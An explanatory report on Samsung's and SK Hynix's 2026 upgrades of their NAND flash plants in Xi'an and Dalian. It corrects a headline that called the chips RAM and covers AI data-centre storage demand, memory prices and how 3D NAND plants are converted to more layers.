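# Samsung's and SK Hynix's upgrades of their memory-chip plants in China

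## What was reported in October 2026, and was it about RAM?

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are the world's two largest makers of memory chips, and both make a good part of their output in China. Samsung has a plant in Xi'an, in the northwest. SK Hynix has one in Dalian, in the northeast, and another in Wuxi, inland from Shanghai. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of certain chipmaking machines to China, including those to foreign-owned plants. Both companies have therefore had to decide how much to invest in factories they can't freely modernize.

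On October 21, 2026, Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were modernizing their memory-chip plants in China. Four unnamed sources told the news agency that the upgrades, at Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Dalian, were meant to meet demand from AI data centers and hold off a fast-growing Chinese competitor. Both plants make NAND flash, which keeps its data when the power is off, rather than RAM. According to the fullest account in Chinese, 金融界's *传三星、SK海力士寻求升级中国工厂* (2026), the companies want the plants to make chips with more than 200 layers of memory cells, on a par with their lines in Korea. That description fits Samsung better, since its target for Xi'an is 286 layers, the same as its most advanced flash on sale outside China. SK Hynix is aiming for 240 or more layers in Dalian but sells chips with up to 321 elsewhere.

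Both companies confirmed to Reuters that work was under way in consultation with Washington. According to Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026), a short item in the Russian business daily Kommersant, Samsung confirmed a modernization, while SK Hynix spoke of installing equipment in Dalian in coordination with the US government. In a statement quoted by the Chinese news site Phoenix in 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), Samsung said the upgrade complied with US export rules and served growing demand from customers worldwide, including American ones. It said it was neither expanding capacity nor building new facilities.

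Neither company disclosed its production plans, so the layer counts and dates for the two plants come from the four unnamed sources. According to 金融界, three of them described the move to 240 layers or more at Dalian, and two described what Xi'an makes now. Samsung's timetable, from 5,000 wafers a month of the new chip in December 2026 to 40,000 a month a year later, came from one person, as did the information that SK Hynix already has permission to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian.

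The biggest gap in the report concerns US licenses, which both companies need every year to install American machines in China, such as the etchers that cut channels through the layers of a flash chip. Reuters could not establish how far the US authorities had licensed the equipment needed for the upgrades, as the Korean reporter 권 (2026) also noted in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licenses, gave Reuters no direct answer. It repeated its 2025 position that it would license what the existing plants need to operate, but not expansion or technological upgrades. Both companies confirmed upgrades in consultation with the US government, but consultation does not mean that it licensed them, so it remains unclear what Washington agreed to.

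The trade press had already reported the plans. In early 2025 the market research firm TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung would set up a 286-layer line in Xi'an in the second half of that year. In March 2026 TrendForce (2026) passed on Korean reports that Samsung was speeding up its conversion and that SK Hynix was moving to restart investment in Dalian. In August *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash plants through 2027. Reuters added the companies' own confirmation and a schedule for Samsung through the end of 2027.

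### The RAM headline

Many readers met the story through Tom's Hardware, a site for PC enthusiasts. Its article *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories*, by Oliver Haslam, retold the Reuters report the same day under a headline about "advanced RAM chips" and "the threat from CXMT" (ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of RAM). The headline gets both details wrong. In the Reuters report, the chips are flash and the competitor is a different Chinese company, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC).

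Haslam's opening sentence identifies the right product, NAND flash, and introduces Samsung and SK Hynix as its biggest makers. The next two sentences bring in CXMT and then the "AI RAM market", as though these were all one business. Reuters's headline, judging by the link in Коммерсантъ, mentioned only "more advanced chips", which left others to work out the type of chip.

RAM and flash are both memory chips, and the same company often makes both, but they do different jobs. RAM usually means DRAM, dynamic random-access memory, which holds the data a processor is working on. Each DRAM cell stores a bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it. DRAM loses its data without power, but the processor can read and write it very fast.

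A NAND flash cell traps charge behind an insulating barrier, where it stays for years without power. Flash is slower than DRAM but much cheaper for the same amount of data, so phones, PCs and data centers use it for storage. A solid-state drive (SSD) combines NAND chips with a controller that manages them, and an enterprise SSD is the version for data centers. Enterprise SSDs made up 48% of NAND bits shipped in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate cited in Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026).

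"AI RAM" usually means high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is also a type of DRAM. The manufacturer stacks several DRAM chips, wires them together vertically and places the stack right beside an AI processor, so that a lot of data can move between the two at once. The word "stack" also causes confusion, because flash makers stack memory cells. An HBM stack consists of up to a dozen or so separate chips, whereas the 286 layers of Samsung's flash are levels of memory cells inside a single chip. 권 explains that manufacturers add these layers to fit more data onto the same area.

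Making more advanced chips at Xi'an and Dalian increases the supply of flash storage, but it does not directly increase the supply of RAM for PCs or HBM for AI processors. A manufacturer cannot switch a flash line to DRAM without replacing much of the equipment.

China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026) describes CXMT as China's largest DRAM manufacturer and YMTC as the only Chinese company able to make modern layered NAND from start to finish. Both were preparing to go public in the summer of 2026, so they often appeared in the same articles. Their names are also easy to confuse, because both include "Memory Technologies" and are abbreviated to four letters.

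Readers who mistake CXMT for the rival in the Reuters report are likely to attribute YMTC's market share to it too. YMTC held 38.5% of the Chinese NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia, and both 권 and 凤凰网 correctly give that figure as YMTC's. CXMT held 10% of the global DRAM market by revenue in the same quarter, according to TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026). The two percentages cover different products in different territories, so comparing them doesn't show which company is stronger.

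CXMT has little presence yet in HBM, the most advanced kind of RAM. SK Hynix took 58% of the world's HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and the American company Micron took 21% each, according to Counterpoint figures in The Korea Times' *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* (2026). Analysts told the newspaper that CXMT's contribution to HBM was negligible and that its technology overall was three to four years behind that of the Korean makers.

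Like Tom's Hardware, Коммерсантъ did not relay the Reuters report exactly. It added American and Taiwanese companies to the competitors and attributed the motive to analysts, while the Chinese and Korean accounts attribute it to the four sources.

### What each plant makes

A list of the companies' plants in China offers another check on the headline, because a company can upgrade RAM production there only if it already has some. The relevant plants are those that process wafers, which are thin discs of silicon on which a manufacturer builds many chips side by side before cutting them apart. Plant size is usually measured in wafers processed per month. SK Hynix also has a factory in Chongqing, but it only packages chips, which means putting finished silicon into housings with electrical contacts.

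Wafers per month is a count of discs, not of the storage they hold. If a plant replaces an older flash chip with one that has twice the layers, each disc holds far more storage, and the plant can ship more storage without processing more wafers. This is how Samsung can talk about meeting growing demand while denying that it is expanding capacity. It also means that the 40,000 wafers a month in Samsung's timetable are a target for the new chip, largely replacing older ones rather than adding to the number of wafers Xi'an makes today.

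Estimates of how much each plant contributes to its owner's output vary. Evertiq's *Samsung, SK Hynix lose US waiver on chip gear for China use* gives the Korea Economic Daily's estimates from 2025. KED Global, the newspaper's English edition, published a figure for Wuxi in 2023. Phoenix's (凤凰网) *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (November 2026) gives TrendForce's estimates for flash.

| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's worldwide output of that product |
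|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND flash | About 40% (Reuters's sources); 35–40% (Evertiq); 30–35% (TrendForce, in 凤凰网) |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, for its subsidiary Solidigm | NAND flash | About 20% (Evertiq); 40–45% (TrendForce, in 凤凰网) |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | About 40% (Evertiq); about 48% in 2023 (KED Global) |

The figures for Xi'an roughly agree. Some of the difference may come from whether they measure wafers or bits, since a plant that makes older chips than the company's Korean plants will have a larger share of the company's wafers than of its bits.

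The estimates for Dalian are harder to reconcile. TrendForce's 40–45% is the share of SK Hynix's NAND made anywhere in China, but Dalian is the company's only plant there that makes NAND wafers, so the two estimates should match. Instead, one is twice the other. They may differ in how they count Solidigm, the American subsidiary that SK Hynix formed from Intel's flash business and that gets all its chips from Dalian. The higher figure is also close to Wuxi's share of SK Hynix's DRAM, so someone may have confused the two plants. The available estimates support only a range for Dalian's share of SK Hynix's NAND, from a fifth to somewhat under a half.

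The table rules out RAM for Samsung. In early 2025 TrendForce described Xi'an as the company's only memory production base outside Korea, and the plant there makes flash. Samsung therefore has no DRAM wafer production in China to upgrade, so the headline was wrong about Samsung regardless of what Reuters's sources said.

An earlier report did concern SK Hynix's RAM production in China. In March 2026, seven months before the Reuters report, TrendForce (2026) relayed a Korean press account of an upgrade at Wuxi from the DRAM generation known as 1z to the next one, 1a. The upgrade prepares the plant to make DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory. According to another Korean newspaper in the same summary, SK Hynix's equipment investment in its Chinese plants grew tenfold in 2025, and about 90% of the year's equipment transactions were for Wuxi. By that count, the company had lately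 been putting far more machinery into RAM in China than into flash. A headline about SK Hynix, Wuxi and CXMT would have been defensible in March, but the October report was about Xi'an, Dalian and YMTC.

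## Why do AI data centers need so much flash memory?

AI processors work on data in HBM and DRAM, but both cost too much per gigabyte to hold everything an AI service must keep. The rest goes on drives. Hard disks are the cheapest, but a disk must move a mechanical arm to reach each new item, which takes about a hundredth of a second. An SSD has no moving parts and can fetch a small item roughly a hundred times faster, which matters most when software reads many small items scattered across a drive. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2025) attributed the move from disks to SSDs in AI data centers to this difference in speed.

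Training uses a large store of text, images and video, which the drives have to deliver fast enough to keep thousands of processors busy. Video takes up far more space than text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which at around four bytes each comes to some 60 terabytes. The largest enterprise SSDs hold more than 100 terabytes, so one drive could hold all of that text.

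During training, operators regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, along with the running averages that the training method keeps for each one. Together these usually take 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, so each checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters is close to a terabyte. Slow drives can leave expensive processors idle during each save.

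Flash has other uses once the model is in service. Many AI services draw on documents that were not in the training data, such as a company's own files. Software converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software looks for the passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the model's input. The vectors alone for a billion passages take up about 4 terabytes, at 1,024 four-byte numbers per vector, and every search reads from scattered locations among them.

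Running models day to day now drives more of the buying than training them does, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, which covers TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, greatly increase the amount of data to retrieve and cache.

### The key-value cache

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. At every layer (here a processing stage in the model, not a level of memory cells in a chip), the model computes two lists of numbers for each token. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value carries the information to pass on. Since neither changes once the model has read the token, the software stores them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the key-value cache, and its size per token is:

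2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parallel parts of a layer that capture different relationships in the text, and the head dimension is the length of each head's key or value. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, about 80,000 times the size of the text. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The cache for one conversation of that length takes 327,680 × 131,072 bytes, or about 43 GB.

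Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processor has 288 GB of HBM. The model's parameters take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, which leaves room for three such caches. Operators usually spread a model over several processors, and most conversations are much shorter, but each additional user still needs another cache.

The table shows roughly how long a processor of that generation needs to read the 43 GB from different kinds of memory.

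| Where the cache is | Approximate reading speed | Time to read 43 GB |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 8,000 GB per second | 5 milliseconds |
| The server's DRAM | 64 GB per second | 0.7 seconds |
| One fast enterprise SSD | 14 GB per second | 3 seconds |
| One hard disk | 0.3 GB per second | 2.5 minutes |

The processor has to read the whole cache for every token it writes, so the cache of an active conversation has to be in HBM. If the processor read it from an SSD, each word would take seconds. But when the user stops to read the answer, or an agent waits for another program to finish, the cache still takes up HBM that other users need.

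The operator could delete the cache and have the model process the text again later. That takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶ in total, not counting the comparisons between tokens. A processor that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need at least 18 seconds. Loading the saved cache from a single SSD takes three seconds, or less if the operator spreads it over several drives. Operators therefore move idle caches first to DRAM, which is faster to read, and then to flash, which has far more room.

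Nvidia has built hardware around this need. TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26* linked SSD demand to Nvidia's BlueField 4, a chip that manages network and storage traffic, and described large SSDs as a critical part of AI computing rather than peripheral storage. By September 2026, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026) was forecasting that customized flash would move closer to AI processors in three phases.

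Engineers are also trying to shrink the cache. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) mentions two compression methods, Nvidia's KVTC and Google's TurboQuant. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the 43 GB to about 11 GB. The amount of flash this will save is hard to predict, because operators may use the freed space to keep more caches or offer longer contexts.

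### Demand and prices in 2026

Data centers had become the biggest market for flash by the middle of 2026. Counterpoint estimates that enterprise SSDs made up 48% of NAND bits shipped in the second quarter. That is roughly consistent with TrendForce's figures, in which servers account for more than 40% of demand and phones and notebooks together for nearly 40%. TrendForce expects demand for enterprise SSDs, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026.

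The money comes mainly from large cloud companies. Global Times put their capital spending for 2026 at about $830 billion, nearly 80% more than the year before. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), which may cover different companies, forecast growth of 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It also forecast that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of this spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Much of that increase comes from higher prices rather than more memory, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory makers' 2027 revenue, so 68% now looks high.

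Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with the manufacturers each quarter. These prices rose most steeply in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) and EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*.

TrendForce predicted that overall NAND prices would rise 10–15% in the third quarter, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Enterprise drive prices rose 20–25%, according to TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). In October, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce's first forecast for the fourth quarter was a 15–20% rise for all NAND. TrendForce cut that forecast to 8–13% in November, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set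 to fall in 2027* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | All NAND, change from previous quarter | Enterprise SSDs |
|---|---|---|
| First | +55–60% | +53–58% |
| Second | +70–75% | No separate figure |
| Third | +10–15% | +20–25% |
| Fourth | +8–13% | Faster rise than in the third quarter (October forecast) |

Most of these are forecasts rather than final prices. Multiplying the midpoints for all NAND gives a late-2026 price about 3.4 times the price a year earlier.

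The five largest listed NAND makers took in $68.87 billion in the second quarter, 77% more than in the first, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026). IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026) reported that they took in $86.25 billion in the third. Neither total includes YMTC, which was not yet listed.

According to the same article, AI services need two kinds of flash drive. TLC drives store three bits in each cell and are faster, while QLC drives store four, which makes them slower but cheaper for large volumes of data.

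### Why supply lags

TrendForce estimated the 2026 NAND shortage at only 4–5%. Even a small shortage can raise prices a lot when the buyers are cloud companies, because a lack of storage could leave much more expensive processors underused.

Manufacturers can't respond quickly with new factories. According to Global Times, a modern wafer plant takes three to five years to build, whereas an upgrade can increase output within one. The Chinese state newspaper was arguing for investment in China, but SK Hynix's construction plans support its point about time. 권 reported that the company broke ground on a plant in Indiana in August 2026. It plans to finish the cleanroom, the dust-free production floor, in October 2028 and begin mass production in the third quarter of 2029. The plant will only stack and package HBM from wafers made in Korea.

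In June 2026, SK Hynix also announced plans to spend 1,100 trillion won, about $710 billion, on three sites in South Korea over the coming decades. It brought forward its schedule for Yongin, south of Seoul, by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet projected demand for AI memory, according to Wang (2026) in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*.

TrendForce found that manufacturers were also giving DRAM priority over flash, including when they decided how to use scarce factory space. For example, SK Hynix's new M15X plant in Cheongju is due to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4, the latest generation of HBM, according to *SK hynix Announces 3Q26 Financial Results* (2026), a company statement reprinted by DIGITIMES. The DRAM shortage even limits the supply of some flash drives, because many SSDs contain a little DRAM. DRAMeXchange reported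 that makers didn't have enough of it for their smaller, high-performance enterprise models.

TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026) for August describes process upgrades as the main source of growth for leading manufacturers, with new plants to follow over the coming years. The Xi'an and Dalian flash plants fit this pattern because they already have buildings, staff and working production lines.

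### How long will the shortage last?

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. In its October results statement, it cited as reasons the difficulty of the most advanced manufacturing processes and the time needed to build plants. It also expects ordinary companies and governments to join the few big firms that have paid for most AI infrastructure so far. Samsung forecast a shortage until 2028 (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

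Both companies benefit if customers believe them, because buyers who fear a shortage are more willing to sign long contracts. SK Hynix's strongest evidence also concerns DRAM and HBM rather than flash. It told investors that it had sold practically all its output of both until 2029, counting contracts still under negotiation. Flash buyers have made shorter commitments. According to IT之家, long-term agreements cover about half of the NAND supply for 2027.

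TrendForce now expects a surplus of flash in 2027. In July it had predicted that the shortage would not ease until the second half of that year. By November, Evertiq reported, it was forecasting that contract prices would fall by 0–5% in the first quarter and that every kind of flash product would get cheaper from the second. Chinese cloud companies, which were short of AI processors and had large inventories, had cut their 2027 orders for enterprise SSDs by more than American companies had added. TrendForce also expects manufacturers to increase the supply of flash by 25–30%, measured in bits.

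Han (2026) reports in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that suppliers acknowledged NAND prices could not rise any further after about 18 months of increases. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, had already dropped by more than 20%.

On December 1, TrendForce forecast that the average NAND price would fall 20–25% between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2027 (东方财富网, *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%*, 2026). Flash would still cost about 2.6 times as much as in late 2025. This helps explain why TrendForce expects NAND revenue to grow by 29% in 2027, to $419.3 billion (IT之家, *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平*, 2026), despite predicting a surplus. TrendForce expects DRAM to remain in short supply.

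High prices may reduce demand for flash. According to TrendForce, QLC flash cost 15 times as much per gigabyte as hard disks, which gives operators a reason to keep rarely used data on disks. Some cloud companies were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, according to DRAMeXchange. 권 reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warned in November that AI companies could need hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital if data centers start up late. Any cut in data center construction would reduce orders for SSDs.

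The memory industry has also often built too much capacity. High prices encourage all the manufacturers to invest at about the same time, so their new output arrives together, sometimes after demand has weakened. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, compared with a profit of 83.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Flash makers were still cutting production in the first half of 2025 to reduce their inventories, according to TrendForce's *3Q25 NAND Flash Contract Prices Projected to Rise 5–10%* (2025).

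Samsung reportedly won't reach its target output of the new chip in Xi'an until late 2027, and TrendForce expects prices to have been falling for most of a year by then. The upgrade could still make sense even if there is a surplus, because chips with more layers can store data at a lower cost per gigabyte. A plant that still makes old chips is likely to become unprofitable first when prices fall.

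## How is a flash-memory plant upgraded?

Flash makers used to fit more data onto a chip by shrinking the cells, which they printed side by side using lithography, the projection of a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Eventually the cells were so small that they held too few electrons to store data reliably. The first chips with vertically stacked cells, known as 3D NAND, went on sale in 2013, and since then manufacturers have mostly added layers instead of shrinking cells. As Patel, Xie and Wong explain in *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken?* (2023), the critical tools are now for deposition, which coats the wafer with thin films, and etching, which removes material. Flash doesn't need EUV, the most precise kind of lithography, which nobody is allowed to ship to China. A flash plant there can keep up with newer generations as long as it can get the right deposition and etching tools.

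### Building a stack of memory cells

A deposition tool first coats the wafer with alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride until there are hundreds, each 20 to 30 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) thick. Each pair of films becomes one layer of memory cells, so a 286-layer chip needs at least 572 films. Film thickness sets the distance between cells, as Semiconductor Digest explains, so a film that is too thick in one place makes the cells there behave differently from the rest.

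The manufacturer then etches the channel holes. It covers the stack with a hard mask, a tough film with a pattern of openings, and an etcher fires ions from an electrically charged gas through the openings. The holes pass through every film and are about 70 times as deep as they are wide. The etcher makes all of the roughly trillion holes on a wafer at the same time, according to slides that Singh (2017) presented for Lam Research, the American company that leads the market for these etchers.

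Deposition tools then line each hole with several more films. Applied Materials' *3D NAND*, a guide from another American toolmaker, describes them from the wall inward: an insulator that blocks electrons, a layer of silicon nitride that traps them, a thin oxide, and a core of silicon that carries current. To write data, the chip applies a high voltage that pulls electrons from the core through the thin oxide into the nitride. The trapped electrons change the voltage at which the cell conducts, and the chip reads the data by testing for that voltage. A three-bit cell has to hold any of eight distinguishable levels of charge, and a four-bit cell any of 16.

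Each layer also needs its own electrical connection. At the edge of the array, the manufacturer cuts the films back into a staircase, so that each one sticks out a little further than the one above. It later adds a vertical metal contact to each step.

The nitride films in the stack are placeholders. The manufacturer cuts long trenches, called slits, down through all the layers, then lets in a chemical that dissolves the nitride but not the oxide. This leaves thin oxide layers with gaps between them, held up by the filled holes. Deposition tools fill the gaps with tungsten. Each sheet of tungsten is a word line, which controls all the cells at its level. Finally, the manufacturer adds contacts and wiring on top to connect the cells to the circuits that read and write them.

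### Why more layers need better tools

More layers require deeper holes, and etching slows with depth because fewer ions reach the bottom. Counterpoint Research's *Scaling to 1,000-Layer 3D NAND in the AI Era* (2024) explains that deep holes also tend to bulge, taper and twist. Cells near the bottom then differ in size from those near the top, which makes their charge levels harder to distinguish.

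In 2023 Patel and colleagues put the practical limit at a depth of 6 to 7 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), or 128 layers at a time. Samsung's V6 was at that limit, with 128 layers in a single stack that Tan measured at 6.6 micrometers high (*Latest 3D NAND Products from YMTC, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron*, 2023).

One way around the limit is to make the films thinner. Samsung says V9 has the industry's thinnest "mold", its term for the stack of films. But thinner films leave narrower gaps, which makes it harder to remove all the nitride and fill the space with metal. The metal also causes problems in deep contacts. Applied Materials warns that tungsten can close off the top of a contact before the bottom is full, which traps corrosive gas, and that its tension can bend the wafer and crack nearby structures.

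The other way is to build the chip in several stacks, called decks. The manufacturer deposits and etches one deck, then builds a second on top and etches it so that the new holes meet the old ones. AnandTech's *Samsung Starts Mass Production of 9th Generation V-NAND* gives two decks of 118 layers for V8 and two of about 145 for V9. If V9 has 286 layers in total, each deck has 143, which is more than a whole V6 chip has.

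A second deck repeats many of the most expensive steps, and the manufacturer has to align the two sets of holes very precisely. *2022 NAND* (Patel, 2022) suggested that this was why Samsung was slow to introduce its 176-layer generation, the first with two decks, since its single-deck 128-layer chip may have been cheaper per bit. SK Hynix's newest flash needs three decks to reach 321 layers, according to TechInsights' *SK hynix H25GTD0 321-Layer (V9) 1 Tb TLC 3D NAND Process Flow*.

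Better etchers reduce the number of decks. In cryogenic etching, the etcher keeps the wafer below freezing, which brings more of the reactive gas to the bottom of the hole and limits damage to its sides. Lam says its newest version can etch holes 10 micrometers deep and works 2.5 times as fast as conventional etching, according to a Counterpoint Research paper that promotes Lam's technology. Patel and colleagues expected Tokyo Electron's cryogenic etcher to threaten Lam's hold on channel-hole etching.

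The table lists some of the main suppliers for each step.

| Step | American makers | Japanese makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositing the oxide and nitride films | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron | Piotech |
| Etching channel holes and slits | Lam Research | Tokyo Electron | AMEC |
| Lining the holes | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Kokusai Electric, Tokyo Electron | Naura |
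| Cutting the staircase | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC |
| Filling the word lines with tungsten | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron | AMEC |

Kokusai specializes in machines that coat many wafers at once, and SemiAnalysis describes NAND as the biggest use for Kokusai's equipment. The Chinese toolmakers have less experience with the deepest holes. Even so, Samsung and SK Hynix were testing Chinese tools in their Chinese plants in the summer of 2026 as a precaution against tighter US controls, according to a headline on the news site that published 赵's *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地*.

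### Charge-trap and floating-gate cells

Samsung's flash uses the charge-trap cells described above. Silicon nitride is an insulator, so electrons stay where they land. A single nitride film can therefore run the whole height of the hole and serve every cell in it. When Samsung adds layers, it has to line a deeper hole with the film, but it doesn't have to shape the storage part of each cell separately.

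The Dalian plant still uses a floating-gate design from Intel, its former owner. Each cell stores its charge on a separate piece of conductive silicon surrounded by insulation. Because electrons move freely through a conductor, a continuous film would let the charge spread from cell to cell. The manufacturer therefore has to make a pocket beside the hole at every level, fill it with silicon and separate it from the pockets above and below. This takes up room in the already very narrow hole.

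Intel dealt with the problem by keeping its decks short. *2021 NAND Flash Updates from ISSCC* (Tallis, 2021) reports that Intel built its 144-layer chip from three decks of 48 layers instead of two of 72. Tallis reasoned that Intel could reuse most of the process from its 96-layer chip and add a third deck. The shorter holes also helped keep the cells uniform, but the extra deck reduced the number of wafers the factory could process.

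The 192-layer generation now in production at Dalian has four decks of 48 layers, according to Patel and colleagues. SK Hynix's own 238-layer chip, which uses charge traps, has two decks of 119. The Dalian chip therefore needs twice as many rounds of film deposition, etching and filling as the 238-layer chip, even though it has fewer layers.

Floating gates have an advantage in bits per cell. Patel noted that Solidigm made most of its flash with four bits per cell, whereas most charge-trap flash had three. The fourth bit lets the same number of cells hold a third more data, which makes up for some of the extra cost. Solidigm also hoped to make a five-bit version of the 192-layer chip, but Patel and colleagues reported that it failed because it cost too much to make.

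Such a plant could reach 240 layers in two obvious ways. It could add a fifth deck of 48 layers, which would keep the familiar process but lengthen it again. Or it could switch to charge traps, which would need fewer decks but change much of the process at once, including some of the tools. Customers would also have to test the new drives before buying them in quantity.

### What changes on the factory floor

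A plant can keep much of its equipment when it moves to a new generation of flash. The cleanroom and the system that carries wafers between machines stay, as do most of the lithography, cleaning and inspection tools. Manufacturers already make the channel holes about as small and as close together as they can, so the patterns the lithography tools print don't change much.

The etchers and deposition tools change most. Toolmakers can often refit an existing machine with a stronger power supply, better temperature control or new gas lines. Lam told investors in early 2025 that its upgrade revenue had reached a record, mainly because of NAND conversions, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

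Refitting isn't always enough. The holes in V9 are so deep that Samsung has decided to buy additional etchers for Xi'an to produce it reliably, 赵 reports. V9 also has a new type of contact to the word lines, which passes through the layers, according to TechInsights' *3D NAND*. Making V9 therefore takes new process steps as well as more of the old ones.

The same floor usually processes fewer wafers after a conversion, because each wafer spends longer in the etchers and deposition tools and goes through some of them again for every additional deck. Adding machines can compensate, but only if there is room for them. TechInsights' *Why Micron’s Singapore NAND Expansion Marks a New Phase of Capacity Planning* (2026) concluded that Micron's new cleanroom in Singapore, costing about $24 billion, was mainly intended to stop its wafer output from falling as the process became longer and more complex.

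Lam expects the industry's capacity for NAND wafers to be more than 20% below its peak by the end of 2026, according to AlphaStreet's *Lam Research Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Besides conversions, the drop reflects changes such as SK Hynix's switch of a flash plant in Cheongju to DRAM, which TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND* (2026) mentions. The 20% figure is therefore better evidence that the industry can manage with fewer wafers than of how much capacity a plant loses in a single conversion.

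Manufacturers have relied on conversions for years. Between 2018 and 2022, the industry's NAND capacity, measured in bits, grew by more than 30% a year while its spending on equipment stayed at around $15 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. Micron kept its wafer starts mostly unchanged and grew by improving its processes. Lam estimates that converting the world's existing NAND lines to more than 200 layers will cost about $40 billion, and now expects most of that spending before the end of 2027. Lam is a supplier and would receive a good share of the money.

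Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix has disclosed how long its lines stand idle during a conversion. The closest available figure comes from a schedule for Xi'an in 凤凰网, in which equipment arrives around February 2027 and the conversion finishes in November, about nine months for 20–30% of the plant's V6 lines. Individual machines may be idle for much less time, because a manufacturer can convert them in groups while the others keep running. It has to let the old wafers finish, refit the tools, and run test wafers until enough of the chips work. Even then, the first new chips take a while to appear, because a wafer typically spends about three months or more in a flash plant.

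### How much more data can the same number of wafers hold?

The effect of an upgrade depends mainly on bit density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of chip. Suppose that a plant processes 40,000 wafers a month, Samsung's reported target for V9 in Xi'an at the end of 2027, and makes only one generation of chip. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Each wafer is 300 millimeters across, and chips cover its whole area of about 70,700 square millimeters. In practice, a manufacturer loses 7–8% to incomplete chips around the edge, but the share is similar for all three generations.
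- The yield, meaning the share of chips that work, is 90%. 凤凰网 puts V9's in the low 90s. Using one figure for all three generations isolates the effect of density.
- All the chips store three bits per cell.
- The densities are 6.96 gigabits per square millimeter for V6 and 11.55 for V8, both from Tan, and 17 for V9, from Tom's Hardware's *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND*.

Each wafer's capacity is the wafer's area times the density times the yield. For V6 that is 70,700 × 6.96 × 0.9, or about 443,000 gigabits. Dividing by eight converts this to 55 terabytes. The plant gets 2.2 million terabytes, or 2.2 exabytes, from 40,000 wafers.

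| Generation | Data per wafer | Data from 40,000 wafers a month | Wafers needed to match 40,000 of V6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V6 (128 layers) | 55 terabytes | 2.2 exabytes | 40,000 |
| V8 (236 layers) | 92 terabytes | 3.7 exabytes | 24,100 |
| V9 (286 layers) | 135 terabytes | 5.4 exabytes | 16,400 |

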